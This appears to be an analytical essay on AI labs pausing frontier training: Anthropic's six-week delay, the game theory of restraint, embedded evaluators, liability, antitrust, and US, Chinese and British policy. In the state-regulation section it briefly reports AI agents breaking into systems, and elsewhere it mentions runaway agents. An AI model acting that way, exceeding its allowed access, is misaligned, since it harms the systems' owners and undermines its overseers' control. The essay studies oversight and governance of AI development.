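The losses from Anthropic's delay are still to come. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic would otherwise keep adding $10 billion a month to its annualized revenue, and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, the company would take in about $14 billion less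 over the following year. The true loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic will keep winning new customers with its existing models.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That added more than $100 billion to the value of a company worth at least $1.5 trillion, far more than the sales it might lose. If markets usually reacted like this, developers would gain financially by holding back, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

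A single morning's trading can't establish that. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and these might have raised the price by making its models look more powerful. AI stocks fell in September when Amodei and other leaders first called for a slowdown. Investors may welcome a six-week delay at one company but fear an industry-wide slowdown, which would threaten the sales they are counting on to pay for new data centres.

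### Doubts about the motives

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms, did not think Anthropic's proposal in June was "a genuine call to slow down" and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's refusal to join OpenAI's pause in August supports his view. Its own delay in November is weak evidence against it, since the delay was only six weeks.

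Some sceptics think the companies want rules that protect them from competition. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators could do this, because a company with billions of dollars in sales can afford them more easily than a newcomer. Amodei's proposed law would reduce this problem by exempting companies far from the frontier. A limit on capability would expose the leaders to more competition, because it would stop them from advancing while others caught up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would therefore support mandatory testing and oppose limits on capability.

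The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI do not look like attempts to raise the share price, though the companies' share offerings have prompted suspicion. Warning that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. But Amodei's September essay came before the offering and helped to push AI stocks down, which was unlikely to help the sale. Altman said the same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, according to Martin. A company that expects heavy regulation may still gain from appearing to welcome it.

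OpenAI also had a practical reason to consider a pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company ran short of computing power in September because Astra was so popular, and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that aren't training the next model can serve customers of the current one. A developer therefore loses less by pausing during a shortage than it seems to, although the extra monitoring uses some of the same chips.

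Anthropic also has critics among people who fear AI. More than 100 people protested at its headquarters on its first day of trading, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI company. Anthropic may have slowed down partly to answer these critics. That would make its motives less pure, but it would also suggest that public criticism can change a developer's incentives.

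Chinese experts suspected that the whole American debate was a plan to contain China, and Amodei's proposals do combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports. Beijing could see this as an offer to slow down from a country that is working to stay ahead. However, Anthropic's delay gives up some of the American lead without waiting for China to do anything. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a six-week delay would be about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

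Companies' responses to binding rules may be a better test of their sincerity than anything they publish. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose positions the companies take in public. Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that the company didn't have such a policy yet and called that "the big issue".

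### How much time one developer can buy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". He treats it as one of the main things humanity needs to get through the arrival of advanced AI, along with progress on safety and good ways to evaluate risk. One developer can hold back alone, or many can do it together, and the time they gain depends greatly on which they do.

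Suppose developer A is eight weeks ahead of developer B, and B keeps working at the same speed. If A waits six weeks, the most advanced AI in the world arrives six weeks later. If A waits twelve weeks, B overtakes it after eight, so the last four weeks of waiting delay nothing. A developer acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead, and one that is tied for first can't delay it at all.

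The same limit applies to groups of companies. If American companies are a few months apart, any one of them can gain a few months at most. If they are all six to twelve months ahead of China, they can gain six to twelve months by acting together. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than American companies could gain without either an agreement with China or controls that slow it down. Each of his three steps extends the time available but requires more people to agree.

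A pause by one developer can still be worthwhile if the danger comes from that developer's own mistakes. Anthropic wants its six weeks mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, and both would make Anthropic's models safer even if no rival paused. In Polborn's contest, restraint by anyone except the leader does nothing, but real developers don't share every risk, so a pause by one of them should help a little.

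Its example might also spread, as the promise to admit evaluators did. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, which proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). However, copying a six-week delay takes much longer than copying an idea.

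### Inspectors and binding limits

The best remedy depends on which game the developers are playing. In the assurance game between A and B, each holds back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. Suppose that A starts at 50%, and that evaluators working inside B would discover a secret effort to build a more capable model 80% of the time. If they report nothing, A's confidence rises to 83%, so it holds back. If they would discover the effort only half the time, A's confidence rises to just 67%, and A still goes ahead. For A to hold back, the evaluators would have to catch more than two out of three secret projects.

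This is why embedded evaluators matter more than their small role in Amodei's plan suggests. With an employee's access, they might be able to tell whether a company has quietly trained a better model, which someone who sees only finished models can't do. They would have to be allowed to tell rivals, or at least a regulator, what they found. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that make a slowdown verifiable and bind them all at the same time.

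In a prisoner's dilemma, developer A would push on even if it knew developer B was holding back, so inspections need to be backed by a penalty. Amodei's proposal to let testers block training and releases would provide one. It would also work if the threshold account is right, because a law that forbids the next step applies to a developer whether or not it has rivals. The proposal could still fail, because nobody knows where the limit should be and officials could set it in the wrong place.

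States have begun to regulate frontier AI. On September 3, as companies were reporting break-ins by their own AI agents, the sponsors of three leading state laws called those incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules. An industry that preferred weak rules would instead want a mild federal law that overrode strict state ones.

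### Lawsuits and antitrust law

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doesn't think it is enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up."

The threat of a lawsuit should add little deterrence against a catastrophe, because the stopping rule for a single developer already assumes that a catastrophe would cost the developer its whole business, and a court can't take more than that. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $250 billion could pay for only 2.5% of it. The threat should work much better against smaller accidents, which a company would survive and have to pay for. Those accidents also provide warnings, and liability might lead companies either to investigate them more carefully or to keep quieter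 about them.

Antitrust law may also make restraint harder. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to delay better AI models would look similar, even if every company signed it out of fear. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, raised the same problem.

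Companies can legally copy each other's precautions if each decides for itself, as Altman did with the evaluators. This may be enough in an assurance game, where the first company to hold back gives the others a reason to follow. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where the companies would need a contract with penalties, which would worry antitrust lawyers. A government could approve and supervise a narrow safety agreement that lets companies discuss waiting periods but not prices. It could also impose a limit itself, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

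### Washington, Beijing and London

President Trump refused to support a slowdown in September, saying that whoever won AI would win. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Someone who believes that will reject any limit that binds only American companies, even an effective one.

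The same administration has nevertheless held up particular models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan says these decisions were made with few rules and little transparency. They show that a government can stop a release quickly when it wants to. But restricting one company's model gives its rivals an opportunity, and when restrictions are unpredictable, developers can't tell what the others will have to do.

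The US government has also issued a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He still wants Congress to require them, so he evidently doesn't expect encouragement to be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma he would be right, since each company would do better by praising the accord and ignoring it. If the companies are in an assurance game, a public standard could help even without penalties by giving them all the same level to match.

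Contacts with China are at an earlier stage. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack and let both learn from each other's near misses, but it wouldn't let either check whether the other had slowed down. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic's June proposal resembles, allowed inspectors to visit bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. An AI agreement would have to cover data centres that also do ordinary commercial work, and model copies small enough to fit on a disk.

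Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, the day of the American companies' essays, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Developers in an assurance game need disclosure and independent checks most. The proposal doesn't yet include a limit on capability, which countries would need if each preferred to keep going whatever the others did.
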